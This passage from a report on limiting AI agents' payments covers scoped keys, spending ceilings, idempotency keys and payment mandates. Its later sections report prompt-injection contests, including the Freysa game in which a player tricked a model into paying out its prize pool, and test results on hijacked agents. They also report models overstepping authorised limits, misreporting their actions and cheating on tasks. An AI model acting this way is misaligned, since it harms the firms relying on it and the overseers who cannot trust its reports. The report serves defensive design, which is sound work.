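Separate keys also make it easier to find out what happened. Crosley points out that an instruction in a prompt can fail silently, whereas a server's refusal leaves an entry in the log. If five agents share one key, the entry may not show which of them made the request.

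The drawback is that the firm has more keys to store and replace. The advice reproduced by skills.cat is to create the new key, give it to the software that needs it, and only then revoke the old one. Revoking the old key first would leave the agent without a working key until the new one is in place.

Even a key for a single agent allows more than any one task requires. The invoice agent's key allows a payment to the paper merchant even on a day when the agent owes nothing. SkillScope, a research paper Crosley cites, examined this problem in skills, which are packages of instructions for agents. An action that is appropriate for one request can be excessive for another. The researchers confirmed excessive actions in 7,039 skills, and say that restricting permissions with their software reduced the number of such actions by 88.56%. An ordinary scoped key cannot adapt this way because its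 record stays the same between tasks.

### Keeping the real secret with a broker

The private key of an ordinary blockchain wallet has no scope record to limit what it can do. Abba Baba (2026), a small vendor of software for agents, points out that if a faulty software library or a badly configured log exposes the key, whoever finds it controls the whole wallet.

A wallet company such as Fireblocks avoids this by acting as a broker that holds the private key and signs on the agent's behalf. The agent gets an API key or another token, and the broker keeps the scope record for that token. *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* (Cohler, Nickerson and Kim, 2025) announced Coinbase's version, which keeps private keys in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that other software cannot read. Developers use an API to request signatures and set rules for transactions, and never handle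 the private keys. Tari's wallet program is also a broker, though the customer may run it.

An agent's token differs most from a wallet's private key after a leak. If the token leaks, the firm can revoke it and create another without changing the wallet's address or moving its money. With an ordinary wallet, a leaked private key forces the firm to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it. But until the firm notices that a token has been stolen, the broker will sign whatever the thief requests within the token's scope, so a token that allows everything is not much safer than the private key.

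Some companies instead recommend that trading bots sign transactions themselves. Parcl's *Agent keys* recommends that the bot hold its own private key, which the customer authorises to trade on the account. This avoids the delay of sending each transaction to an enclave for a signature, and the key never leaves the customer's own computers. The delay may matter to a bot that competes on speed, but hardly to an agent that pays invoices.

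Cards can be restricted in a similar way. With sellers that support it, Stripe lets the agent pay with a Shared Payment Token, which the firm creates from its card and restricts to that seller. The seller does not receive the card number. At an ordinary web checkout, the agent still has to enter a card number, and Stripe suggests a single-use card for those purchases.

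## How per-transfer and per-period ceilings work

The record for the invoice agent's key ends with three ceilings: $200 per transfer, $1,000 a day and $20,000 a month. The per-period ceilings take more work to enforce than the per-transfer ceiling because the server has to count accepted payments that have not settled yet.

### The payment check, step by step

Call the requested amount a, the per-transfer ceiling M and the per-period ceiling B. For each window, such as a day or a month, the server keeps two figures. P is the total of settled payments, and R is the total of reservations, the amounts set aside for payments still under way. The running total is P + R. When a request arrives, the server goes through these steps:

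1. Refuse the request unless a is greater than zero.
2. Refuse it if a is greater than M.
3. Refuse it if P + R + a is greater than B in any window.
4. Add a to R in every window.
5. Send the payment.
6. If the payment settles, move the amount from R to P. If no payment went out, subtract it from R.

The first step blocks negative payments, which would lower the running total and so create new budget. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software library for agents that had this fault. Version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing a negative share of it to another agent. The next version fixed this.

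The database has to run the third and fourth steps as one indivisible operation, or two requests could both pass against the same total. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a check of this kind for cryptocurrency wallets, which reserves the amount in every window without processing any other request in between. *Provable Authority* (2026), a design for authorising transactions by people and agents, uses a ledger that handles competing requests one at a time. If the budget covers only one of them, the ledger refuses the other.

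A reservation counts against the limit as soon as the server makes it, before the payment settles. TigerBeetle's *Two-Phase Transfers*, the manual of a database for financial transactions, gives the example of an account that has received 100 and paid out 70. The database immediately refuses a reservation of 50, since 70 + 50 is more than 100.

A payment may settle for less than the reservation. In another of TigerBeetle's examples, the database reserves 123, pays out 100 and returns the other 23. This is useful when nobody knows the price in advance, as with x402 sellers who charge for what the buyer used. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, applies the same method to spending on language models by reserving the most that a call could cost and then refunding the difference. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) never lowers an entry in its ledger.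 This is simpler to implement correctly, but a petrol pump's $175 hold would use up $175 of the budget even if the driver bought only $40 of fuel.

The hardest case is a payment with an unknown outcome, perhaps because the connection to the bank broke just after the request went out. If the server releases the reservation but the payment went through, the running total is too low and the agent can spend that part of the budget again. If the server keeps the reservation but the payment failed, the firm loses only the use of $75 for the rest of the day. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, therefore releases a reservation only when the operation certainly never started. If the outcome stays unclear, it counts the full amount. Wang similarly keeps counting the amount once the wallet has handed over a signed transaction, because the agent could still send it later.

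TigerBeetle can also put a time limit on a reservation, after which the money becomes available again. This seems risky for bank transfers, because the reservation may expire after the money has left.

### Retries and the idempotency key

Suppose the agent pays the paper merchant $75 but never receives the server's reply, so it can't tell whether the payment went through. If the agent resends the request, the server may treat it as a new payment and send another $75, which could easily fit within every ceiling.

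An idempotency key lets a client retry a payment without paying twice. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, defines the key as a unique value that the client generates and the server uses to recognise retries. The client sends the same key with every attempt at the same payment. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe saves the result of the first request and returns it for any later request with that key. If the later request has a different amount or payee, Stripe returns an error. Under the draft standard, the server should also report a conflict if a retry arrives while the first request is still running.

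The server has to look up the key before it applies the ceilings. If the $75 payment brought the day's total to $950, a server that treated the retry as new would calculate $1,025 and refuse it. The agent might then conclude that the merchant was still unpaid.

Providers keep these keys for a limited time. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, keys last at least 24 hours in the first version of its API and 30 days in the second. At Lead Bank, a key is valid for 48 hours. If a payment fails at 5 p.m. on Friday and the agent retries it 64 hours later, at 9 a.m. on Monday, both the 24-hour and the 48-hour key may have expired, and the server could pay again. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that engineers are often advised to keep keys longer than the longest possible retry delay, but that nothing checks whether they do. Stripe advises customers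 with an unresolved payment to stop retrying after 24 hours and check its records to find out what happened.

The key also has to identify the debt rather than the attempt to pay it. If the agent makes up a new key for each attempt, the server treats each one as a new payment. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system for checking agents' transactions and gives the example of an agent that tries to charge a $250 hotel deposit twice by changing the key it sends to the payment provider. The system blocks the second charge because it keeps its own record of the deposit.

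For the invoice agent, the firm's application could build the key from the supplier's account number and the invoice number. Stripe similarly suggests deriving a key from a shopping cart's ID. The invoice-based key would also stop the agent from paying twice if the same invoice arrived twice by email, as long as the provider still had the key on record. Once the provider had deleted the key, the firm would need its own list of paid invoices.

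In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), software computes the key from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a block of time. Including the time lets an agent make an identical payment next month. But a retry just after a block ends would presumably get a new key.

Some payment standards for agents leave this protection optional. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents. The protocol requires an idempotency key on one of its interfaces but not on the other. Without the key, a repeated request could duplicate both the payment and the order.

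Agents handle lost replies badly. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 models tasks in simulated apps and made one of the agent's actions return an error that didn't show whether the action had taken effect. On average, the agents mishandled the error in 49.7% of runs, which is an upper bound because the researchers couldn't always observe the outcome. Of the mishandled runs, 41.3% produced a duplicate effect. In another 51.2%, the app refused the retry, so a rule on the server often prevented the damage.

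Some of the strongest models had little trouble with this error. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.2% of the tasks with it and 96.6% without it. But GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 92.5% without the error to 79.1% with it. A firm therefore can't count on a capable model to handle lost replies well, and idempotency keys take almost no work to add.

### What each ceiling does alone

The per-transfer ceiling, M, limits the loss from a single mistaken transfer, and the per-period ceiling, B, limits the total loss from repeated ones. Four cases show why the invoice agent needs both. In each case, the agent has spent nothing that day and the account holds $60,000.

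| What goes wrong | Only M ($200) | Only B ($1,000 a day) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads $75 as $750 | Refused | Pays $750 | Refused |
| The agent misreads $75 as $7,500 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| A loop pays $75 again and again, with a new key each time | 800 payments empty the account | Stops after 13 payments, at $975 | Stops after 13 payments, at $975 |
| A thief sends the largest payments the server allows | 300 payments of $200 empty the account | One payment of $1,000 | Five payments of $200 |

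In the first case, a daily ceiling alone allows the mistaken transfer and leaves only $250 for the day's other invoices. The per-transfer ceiling, M, blocks that transfer, so the agent can still pay the other invoices.

Once a per-period ceiling of $1,000 is in place, a per-transfer ceiling of $200 does little against a thief, since he gets $1,000 either way. But he has to make five payments to get it, which gives the firm four more chances to notice something odd.

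### Fixed and rolling windows

A server can measure a daily spending limit in two ways. With a fixed window, the running total resets to zero at a set time, usually midnight. With a rolling window, the server adds up the payments from the past 24 hours each time a request arrives.

Fixed windows allow a burst of spending around the reset. A thief with the invoice agent's key can send five payments of $200 at 11:58 p.m. and five more at 12:02 a.m. The server accepts all ten because each group counts toward a different day's ceiling, and $2,000 leaves within four minutes. A rolling window would refuse the second group because the first $1,000 would count until 11:58 the next evening.

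A fixed window also allows larger losses than a rolling one over longer periods. Suppose nobody notices the theft for 72 hours. If that period runs from late Monday evening to late Thursday evening, it touches four dates, so a fixed daily window allows up to $4,000 to leave. A rolling window allows at most $3,000, because each of the three 24-hour stretches is limited to $1,000. In general, over T days (rounded up to a whole number), a fixed daily window allows up to (T + 1) × B and a rolling one up to T × B. The extra B doubles the maximum loss over one day but adds only about 3% over 30 days.

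These figures cover everything the key pays out, including real invoices. If the agent had already paid $900 of invoices on Monday, the thief could take only $100 before midnight.

The time zone of a daily limit also matters. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, the intervals for its card limits start at midnight UTC. In California that is 4 or 5 p.m., depending on the season, so the daily total resets while people are still at work and won't match a Californian firm's own daily accounts.

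A rolling window can delay payments made in batches. Suppose the invoice agent pays its twelve invoices at 10 a.m. on Monday and starts at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Monday's $900 still counts toward the ceiling, so the server accepts one $75 invoice and refuses the next until 10 a.m. The firm could start the batch at the same time each day, or a few minutes later than the day before. It could also raise the ceiling to $1,800 to fit two batches, but a thief could then take $1,800 at once, nearly as much as the $2,000 that a fixed window allows around midnight.

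Wang uses rolling windows for the day and the week, and a calendar window for the month. He notes that an attacker can still spend the rest of the day's budget within seconds. An hourly ceiling would slow the attacker, but it would also slow an agent that pays all its invoices at once. Circle doesn't specify which kind of window it uses, so its customers would have to ask or test.

### Nested ceilings

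Circle customers who set their own transfer limits must specify a maximum per transaction, per day, per week and per month, and each must be no larger than the next. This order makes sense because a daily limit above the weekly one would never block a transfer that the weekly limit allowed.

Ceilings over longer periods limit slow losses. At $1,000 a day, the invoice agent's key could pay out $30,000 over 30 days, but its monthly ceiling stops it at $20,000 if those days fall within one month. A weekly ceiling of $5,000 wouldn't restrict payments from Monday to Friday, because the daily ceiling already limits them to $5,000, but it would keep a thief who had taken that much from taking another $2,000 over the weekend.

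When several limits overlap, Circle and Stripe apply the strictest. A Circle customer, for example, can set one limit for all blockchains and another for a single blockchain. Wang instead accepts a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it. This works when each policy is a separate permission, such as "up to 100 USDC to this vendor". But if a firm adds a $100 limit to tighten an existing $200 limit, the agent can still spend up to $200.

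A single limit can also cover several cards or agents. At Stripe, a cardholder's limit covers all of that cardholder's cards, and a card's limit carries over to its replacement. If the firm sets the limit on the cardholder, an agent that can create cards gains no extra budget from a new one. In Wang's design, an agent's helpers draw on the agent's own budget. If the invoice agent gave a helper $300 of its $1,000, it would have $700 left.

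### What applies when nobody sets a ceiling

A customer who forgets to set a limit gets the provider's default, which varies widely. Circle allows 100 USDC a month. Stripe allows $500 a day on a new card, or $15,000 over 30 days, 150 times Circle's limit. The invoice agent could pay one average invoice a month under Circle's default and six a day under Stripe's. An AWS payment session without a budget has no spending limit.

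Stripe also caps each card authorisation at $10,000. Customers can't adjust this cap, but they can ask Stripe support to remove it. The cap matters if a firm sets only a monthly limit of $20,000. The $500 default applies only to cards with no limit of their own, so this card could apparently spend the month's $20,000 in two purchases on the first day.

A low default is inconvenient, but the customer notices it at once because payments fail, whereas a missing limit may go unnoticed until money is gone. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system that limits companies' spending on language models and turns every new rule on by default, because a cap that someone forgot to enable does nothing and triggers no warning.

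### A prefunded balance

The simplest ceiling is a small balance, which Fireblocks recommends for its vaults. The firm with the invoice agent could do the same by opening a second bank account for the agent with $1,000 in it. The rest of the firm's money would stay in the first account, where the agent's key doesn't work. The server then needs no time windows or policies to enforce the ceiling.

How well the ceiling limits theft depends on how the firm refills the account. If the firm tops the balance up to $1,000 each morning, a thief can take at most $1,000 between refills. If it adds $1,000 each morning whatever the balance, unspent money accumulates, and after a quiet week the account may hold several thousand dollars. An automatic refill that starts whenever the balance runs low removes the ceiling, because the thief's own payments would trigger it.

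A balance doesn't restrict single payments, so the agent could still lose the full $1,000 to one misread invoice. Fireblocks recommends combining a small balance with a per-period ceiling, so that spending stays limited even if the customer misjudges one of them.

### The APEX experiment

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of ceiling in a small experiment. Its server sells data for $10 per request through a simulated version of UPI, India's instant payment system. The server refuses any payment above $10 and any that would take the day's total above $100. A script sent it requests in six scenarios: ordinary use, overspending, two kinds of attack with payment tokens, tokens close to expiry, and retries with the same idempotency key.

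Total spending across the six scenarios fell from $550 without the ceilings to $400 with them, and no scenario with the ceilings exceeded $100. The whole reduction came from ordinary use, which fell from $200 to $100, and overspending, which fell from $150 to $100. Every payment was for $10, so the per-transfer ceiling never refused one, and the experiment tested only the per-period ceiling, B.

The results table shows that the 52.8% success rate given in the abstract "for legitimate requests" is the unweighted average across six scenarios, two of which consist of attacks that were supposed to fail. Excluding the attacks, the server accepted 60 of 90 requests (67%), though in ordinary use it accepted only half.

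That half mostly reflects the test's settings rather than how well the server works. The script attempted twenty $10 purchases in each run, and a $100 ceiling allows only ten. The experiment shows that the code enforces its ceiling and that a ceiling set at half of what an agent needs will block half of its work. It ran on one server with no real money, and Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reflect what happens when many servers share a budget.

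### Choosing M and B

Fireblocks advises customers to set the per-transaction cap to the size of a single payment, for example 1 USDC or less for x402, and the per-period cap to the budget the agent may spend on its own. For a firm with a payment history, past payments are a good basis for the initial caps.

M is fairly easy to choose. The invoice agent's largest invoice is $180, so $200 leaves a little room. A ceiling of $100 would halve the largest possible mistake, but it would also refuse every invoice between $100 and $180. If the provider supports a separate ceiling for each payee, the firm could set $90 for a paper merchant whose invoices have never exceeded $80 and keep $200 for a supplier with larger invoices.

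B is harder, because daily totals vary around the average of $900. Suppose the twelve invoices vary independently, each with a standard deviation of $40. The day's total then has a standard deviation of √12 × $40, or about $139. The $1,000 ceiling is only 0.72 standard deviations above the average, so if the totals roughly follow a normal distribution, the agent would hit it on about 24% of days, or five times a month. To hit it only one day in a hundred, the firm would need a ceiling of about $1,220. If the ceiling resets each calendar day, this would raise the maximum loss over an undetected 72 hours from $4,000 to $4,880.

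The monthly ceiling has a similar problem. It covers 22 working days at $900 a day, but a 31-day month can have 23, which would require $20,700. On the last working day of such a month, the agent would pay two average invoices and the server would reject the other ten.

Invoices often bunch together, for instance at the end of a month, so a formula that assumes independence may set B too low. A safer method is to run the past year's payments through the proposed ceilings and count how many the server would have refused. Someone should first check the largest payments for mistakes and fraud, which would otherwise push the ceiling up. The firm should repeat the test when it takes on new suppliers.

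A ceiling that is too low causes late fees and also makes work for staff, who have to deal with each refused payment. If this happens every week, they may raise the limit far more than necessary or give the agent a company card, which no transfer ceiling covers. Wang proposes that a good set of rules should block or send to a person at most 5% of legitimate requests, a target he has not yet tested. For the invoice agent, that would be about 13 of its 264 invoices a month.

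Warnings can help a firm notice a tight ceiling before it blocks anything. The system in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* can email a warning when a user reaches 90% of an allowance and block further spending at 100%. With a $1,000 ceiling, the invoice agent would trigger the warning on an average day, and the firm would soon stop reading the emails. With a $1,220 ceiling, the warning would come at $1,098, which the agent would reach on about two days a month.

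## The case for relying on the model's own restraint

Suppose the paper merchant bills the firm $90 for paper that nobody ordered. The provider's server would accept the payment, because it checks the amount and the payee but never receives the invoice. The model has the invoice, so it can look for a matching purchase order, find none, and ask someone in accounts before it pays.

Training a model to resist manipulation also protects actions other than payments. The invoice agent may be able to read the firm's email and write to its suppliers. If a hidden instruction leads it to send the suppliers' bank details to a stranger, a spending limit won't stop it, because no money moves. A model that ignores such instructions is safer whichever tool the attacker targets. A model that is told its budget may also be able to plan within it, whereas a payment check only accepts or refuses one request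 at a time.

### Who trusts the model, and how far

The companies that train the models express the most confidence in them. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI told customers they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". Boris Cherny of Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully", in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives a different reason for wanting restraint in the model. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, he points out that some companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. These companies want a model that behaves reasonably by default, presumably because they may have no other safeguards.

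None of them proposes the model as the only safeguard. In a longer statement, reproduced in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Cherny says that attacks on Opus 5 almost never succeed when Anthropic adds two further layers. Anthropic describes both in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and in a setting called Auto Mode, a classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous. OpenAI likewise combines trained refusals with classifiers and later detection to prevent misuse of Astra for hacking. The disagreement is therefore about how much a firm can leave to the model, which depends on how often the model fails.

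### How often attacks succeed

In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents from leading laboratories in a contest organised by Gray Swan. More than 62,000 of the attacks (about 3.4%) succeeded. According to The Decoder, every agent failed at least once, and the successes included illegal financial transactions. A later contest set the harder goal of hijacking an agent without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made over 272,000 attempts against 13 models and that no model withstood them all. An invoice agent hijacked this way would pay the fraudster and still send the firm its usual end-of-day report.

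Developers have since made their models more resistant by training them against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one such attacker, a model that improves by playing against the models it attacks. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses before a wider release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. It gives a success rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, which hide the instruction in an email, file or web page. The second figure is more relevant to the invoice agent, which mostly faces indirect attacks.

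The most useful comparison between models comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers. It contains 1,130 indirect attacks that worked well across models, including some that try to cause unintended financial transactions. Anthropic reports that an attacker given 15 attempts succeeds at least once 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but Gray Swan has since published independent results. On its tracker in late 2026, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A firm that chose Nemotron to save money would lose most of the protection this argument relies on.

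The same model can also be much more vulnerable to attack in one setting than in another. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5 model without extra safeguards, 0.45% of attacks succeeded when the model was writing code, compared with 29.7% when it was using a web browser. The attackers and methods differed, so the browser may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a firm shouldn't apply a figure from coding tests to an agent that collects invoices from suppliers' websites.

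With Auto Mode on, no attack on Mythos 5 or Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. Since 29.7% of attacks had succeeded against Mythos 5 without the outer layers of defense, those layers must have stopped most of them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic about the result for Opus 5, though it notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve the problem. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, at 95% confidence.

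New attacks are a bigger worry than sampling error. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that a commissioned test of Auto Mode in Anthropic's coding tool found an attack success rate of 0.00%, but a researcher's targeted attack later succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. Anthropic warns in its system card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that it remains impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, although models have become much better at blocking specific cases. That view seems right on the current evidence.

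All these tests measure whether a model follows an attacker's instruction. The paper merchant's $90 invoice contains no such instruction, so a good score doesn't show that the model would question it.

### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate can still mean a likely loss if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Take p as 1%, a rate that Anthropic once reported against an attacker who adapts to the defences. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk. The attacker's chances are then:

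- 10 attempts: about 10%
- 100 attempts: about 63%
- 300 attempts: about 95%

To keep the chance of even one success in 300 attempts below 5%, a firm would need a model that fails less than once in about 5,850 attempts.

A contest called Freysa showed the effect with real money in November 2024. Its organisers told a model never to release a pool of cryptocurrency and invited the public to persuade it to do so. Players paid for each message, starting at $10, and 70% of the fees went into the pool. According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, the organisers published the game's code and the model's instructions, so the players knew how the game worked and what the model had been told. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports 195 players and 482 attempts.

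The winner got the money without asking for it, by persuading the model that the payout function was also the one for accepting money and then offering a $100 donation. The model called the function to accept the donation and paid out the whole pool, which The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* puts at $47,316.05. Like Lobstar Wilde, the model was wrong about what its own action would do.

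Freysa resisted 481 of the 482 attempts to win its prize pool, or 99.8%. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the organisers had deliberately left the decision to the model. But the game also protected the pool by charging for each message, whereas emailing a forged invoice to an ordinary firm costs almost nothing. The last message cost $449.22, and a one-in-482 chance at the $47,316 prize was worth about $98, so trying at random at that price would have lost money.

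### Why the simple formula overstates the risk

Attempts on the same agent are not independent. If an attack fails because the model recognises that kind of attack, repeating it another 299 times will probably achieve little. The table compares test results with the formula's predictions from the success rate of a single attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and cover a test where the model operated a graphical interface. The rest come from Opus 5's system card.

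| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

In every row, repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts because successes cluster in a few scenarios. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of all attempts. If the successes had been spread evenly, it would have broken about nine scenarios, but it broke only one. In 40 coding scenarios, it broke 13, compared with about 27 if the successes had been spread evenly.

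The attacker's successes in the computer-use test all came in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 15 of 200 attempts succeeded, or 7.5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 39 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This clustering means most firms face less risk than the average suggests and a few face much more. A firm doesn't know in advance whether its own agent resembles the scenario where attacks succeeded.

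Clustering also does little to stop someone who attacks many firms at once. Suppose one firm in a hundred has an agent that always falls for a certain invoice, and the rest have agents that never do. An attacker who sends the invoice 300 times to one firm has only a 1% chance of succeeding, but one who sends it once to each of 300 firms has about a 95% chance of at least one success, and will average three.

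Some models may resist a whole class of attack. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, summarises results for Claude Mythos Preview. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and still almost never with 100. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have succeeded about 10% of the time. But Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models were scoring at or near the maximum, so the result may partly reflect an easy test.

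Anthropic adds that real attackers usually have a harder time than its test attackers, since they don't know how a firm has set up its agent and each failed attempt raises the risk of detection. That risk depends on someone monitoring the attempts. If the invoice agent discards suspicious invoices without reporting them, the attacker can keep trying.

A model's own resistance to fraud is still useful when there is a spending limit. Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice agent ten forged invoices a month, each attempt is independent, and the agent pays $200 each time it is fooled. With a model that fails 1% of the time, the firm loses an average of $240 a year. At 0.2%, it loses $48. Without a limit, even the more resistant model has about a 21% chance of being fooled at least once a year, which could cost the firm everything in the account.

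### When nobody is attacking

A model may also exceed its authority without any attacker. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI tested for this by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and recording whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

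That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers.

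The next version did worse in OpenAI's own tests. In late September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays the Reuters report, says the model had trouble staying within its authorised limits and telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without asking for instructions.

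Mint reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the model's greater persistence on hard tasks and the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence helps an invoice agent read a bad scan, but it might also lead the agent to look for a company card after the server has refused a payment. Since the model sometimes misreported its actions, a firm should check the provider's record of payments and not rely on the agent's summary.

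OpenAI's tests caught the problem before any customer used the model, which is some reason to trust the models it does release. But the results also show that restraint can get worse from one version to the next. A firm that relies on restraint has to retest the agent at every upgrade, while a $1,000 spending limit enforced by the provider stays the same whichever model the agent uses.

Models also differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested models across 25 scenarios and found cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica. An invoice agent that cheated might mark an unpaid invoice as paid to finish its list.

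### Whether to tell the agent its ceiling

Even if the provider enforces the limits, the firm still has to decide whether to tell the agent what they are. PolicyLayer's *Why Your Agent Shouldn't Know Its Own Spending Limits* argues against telling it. PolicyLayer sells a gateway that checks agents' requests against hidden limits. In its example, an agent tries to charge £600 against a £500 limit, and the gateway replies only that the charge exceeds the per-call policy, without stating the limit.

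PolicyLayer mainly argues that telling an agent its spending limit turns the limit into a target. An agent told it may spend £50,000 a day will treat the money as a budget to use, and if the gateway blocks a £600 charge, the agent will split it into two of £300. PolicyLayer also argues that an attacker can persuade an agent to ignore a rule it has read, and that an agent can't reveal a limit it was never given.

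The risk that someone talks the agent out of its spending limit matters only if the limit is set nowhere but in the prompt. Hiding the limit from the agent doesn't prevent it from splitting a payment into smaller ones. The agent can learn from the gateway's reply that the amount was the problem, and the obvious next step is to try a smaller one. To stop splitting, the firm would need a rule that allows only one payment per invoice.

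The risk of a leak is more serious. If a fraudster learns that the invoice agent can send at most $200, he can forge an invoice for $195 and avoid a refusal that might alert someone. He could also roughly guess the limit from the size of the firm's usual invoices, so keeping it secret gives only modest protection.

PolicyLayer offers no measurements of whether agents spend more when they know their budget. The effect seems plausible for an agent that chooses what to buy, since one with $50 left might buy a $40 dataset when a $10 one would do. It matters much less for the invoice agent, because its suppliers set the amounts.

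On busy days, the invoice agent would benefit from knowing its daily ceiling. Suppose the day's twelve invoices come to $1,060, and the last to arrive is a $90 bill due today. An agent that doesn't know the ceiling pays the other eleven in order of arrival, for $970, and the server refuses the $90 payment, so the firm pays a late fee. An agent that knows the ceiling can put off a $75 invoice that isn't due until next week and pay the rest for $985.

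An unexplained refusal may also lead the agent to retry a payment that can't succeed until midnight, or to look for another way to make it. OpenAI's 48% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol came from difficult or impossible tasks, and a payment over a hidden spending limit is an impossible task for the agent.

To plan well, the agent needs to know both the ceiling and how much is left. If it keeps its own count, it may lose track after a crash, as Lobstar Wilde did with its holdings. It is safer to give the agent a tool that can read the remaining amount from the provider's server but cannot change it. For an agent with more discretion, the firm could put a lower figure in the prompt, such as an expected $30 a day, and keep the server's ceiling at $50. The firm could then compare total spending and refused payments between a month with the figure in the prompt and a month without it.

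## The case for tying each payment to what the user asked for

A spending limit restricts how much an agent may pay, but not what it may pay for. The provider's server would accept the paper merchant's $90 bill for unordered paper because it has no record of what the firm ordered.

Supporters of mandates want the firm to sign a record for each order, such as "ten boxes of paper from this merchant, for at most $80". The server would refuse any payment without a matching record. Accounts departments do much the same when they compare an invoice with a purchase order before paying.

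A purpose is harder to authorise than an amount because someone has to turn the purpose into details that a computer can compare. The firm may want a reliable label printer at a fair price, but a server can only check things like the product code, the seller and the total, so an agent can get all of these right and still buy the wrong printer.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies this idea to online shopping. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.1 came out in 2025 and mainly covered purchases the user approves on the spot. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added purchases an agent makes while the user is away. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

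Version 0.1 had an Intent Mandate for the user's goal, a Cart Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money, and some researchers still use those names. Version 0.2 has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money, each of which can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate covers one finished purchase. The roles and steps below follow version 0.2.

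A mandate depends on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the exact text of a document, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If someone later changes one digit of the price, the verification fails.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company may play several of them:

- The **shopping agent** finds products, assembles the purchase and pays for it.
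- The **merchant** supplies the goods and signs the checkout, which lists the items and prices.
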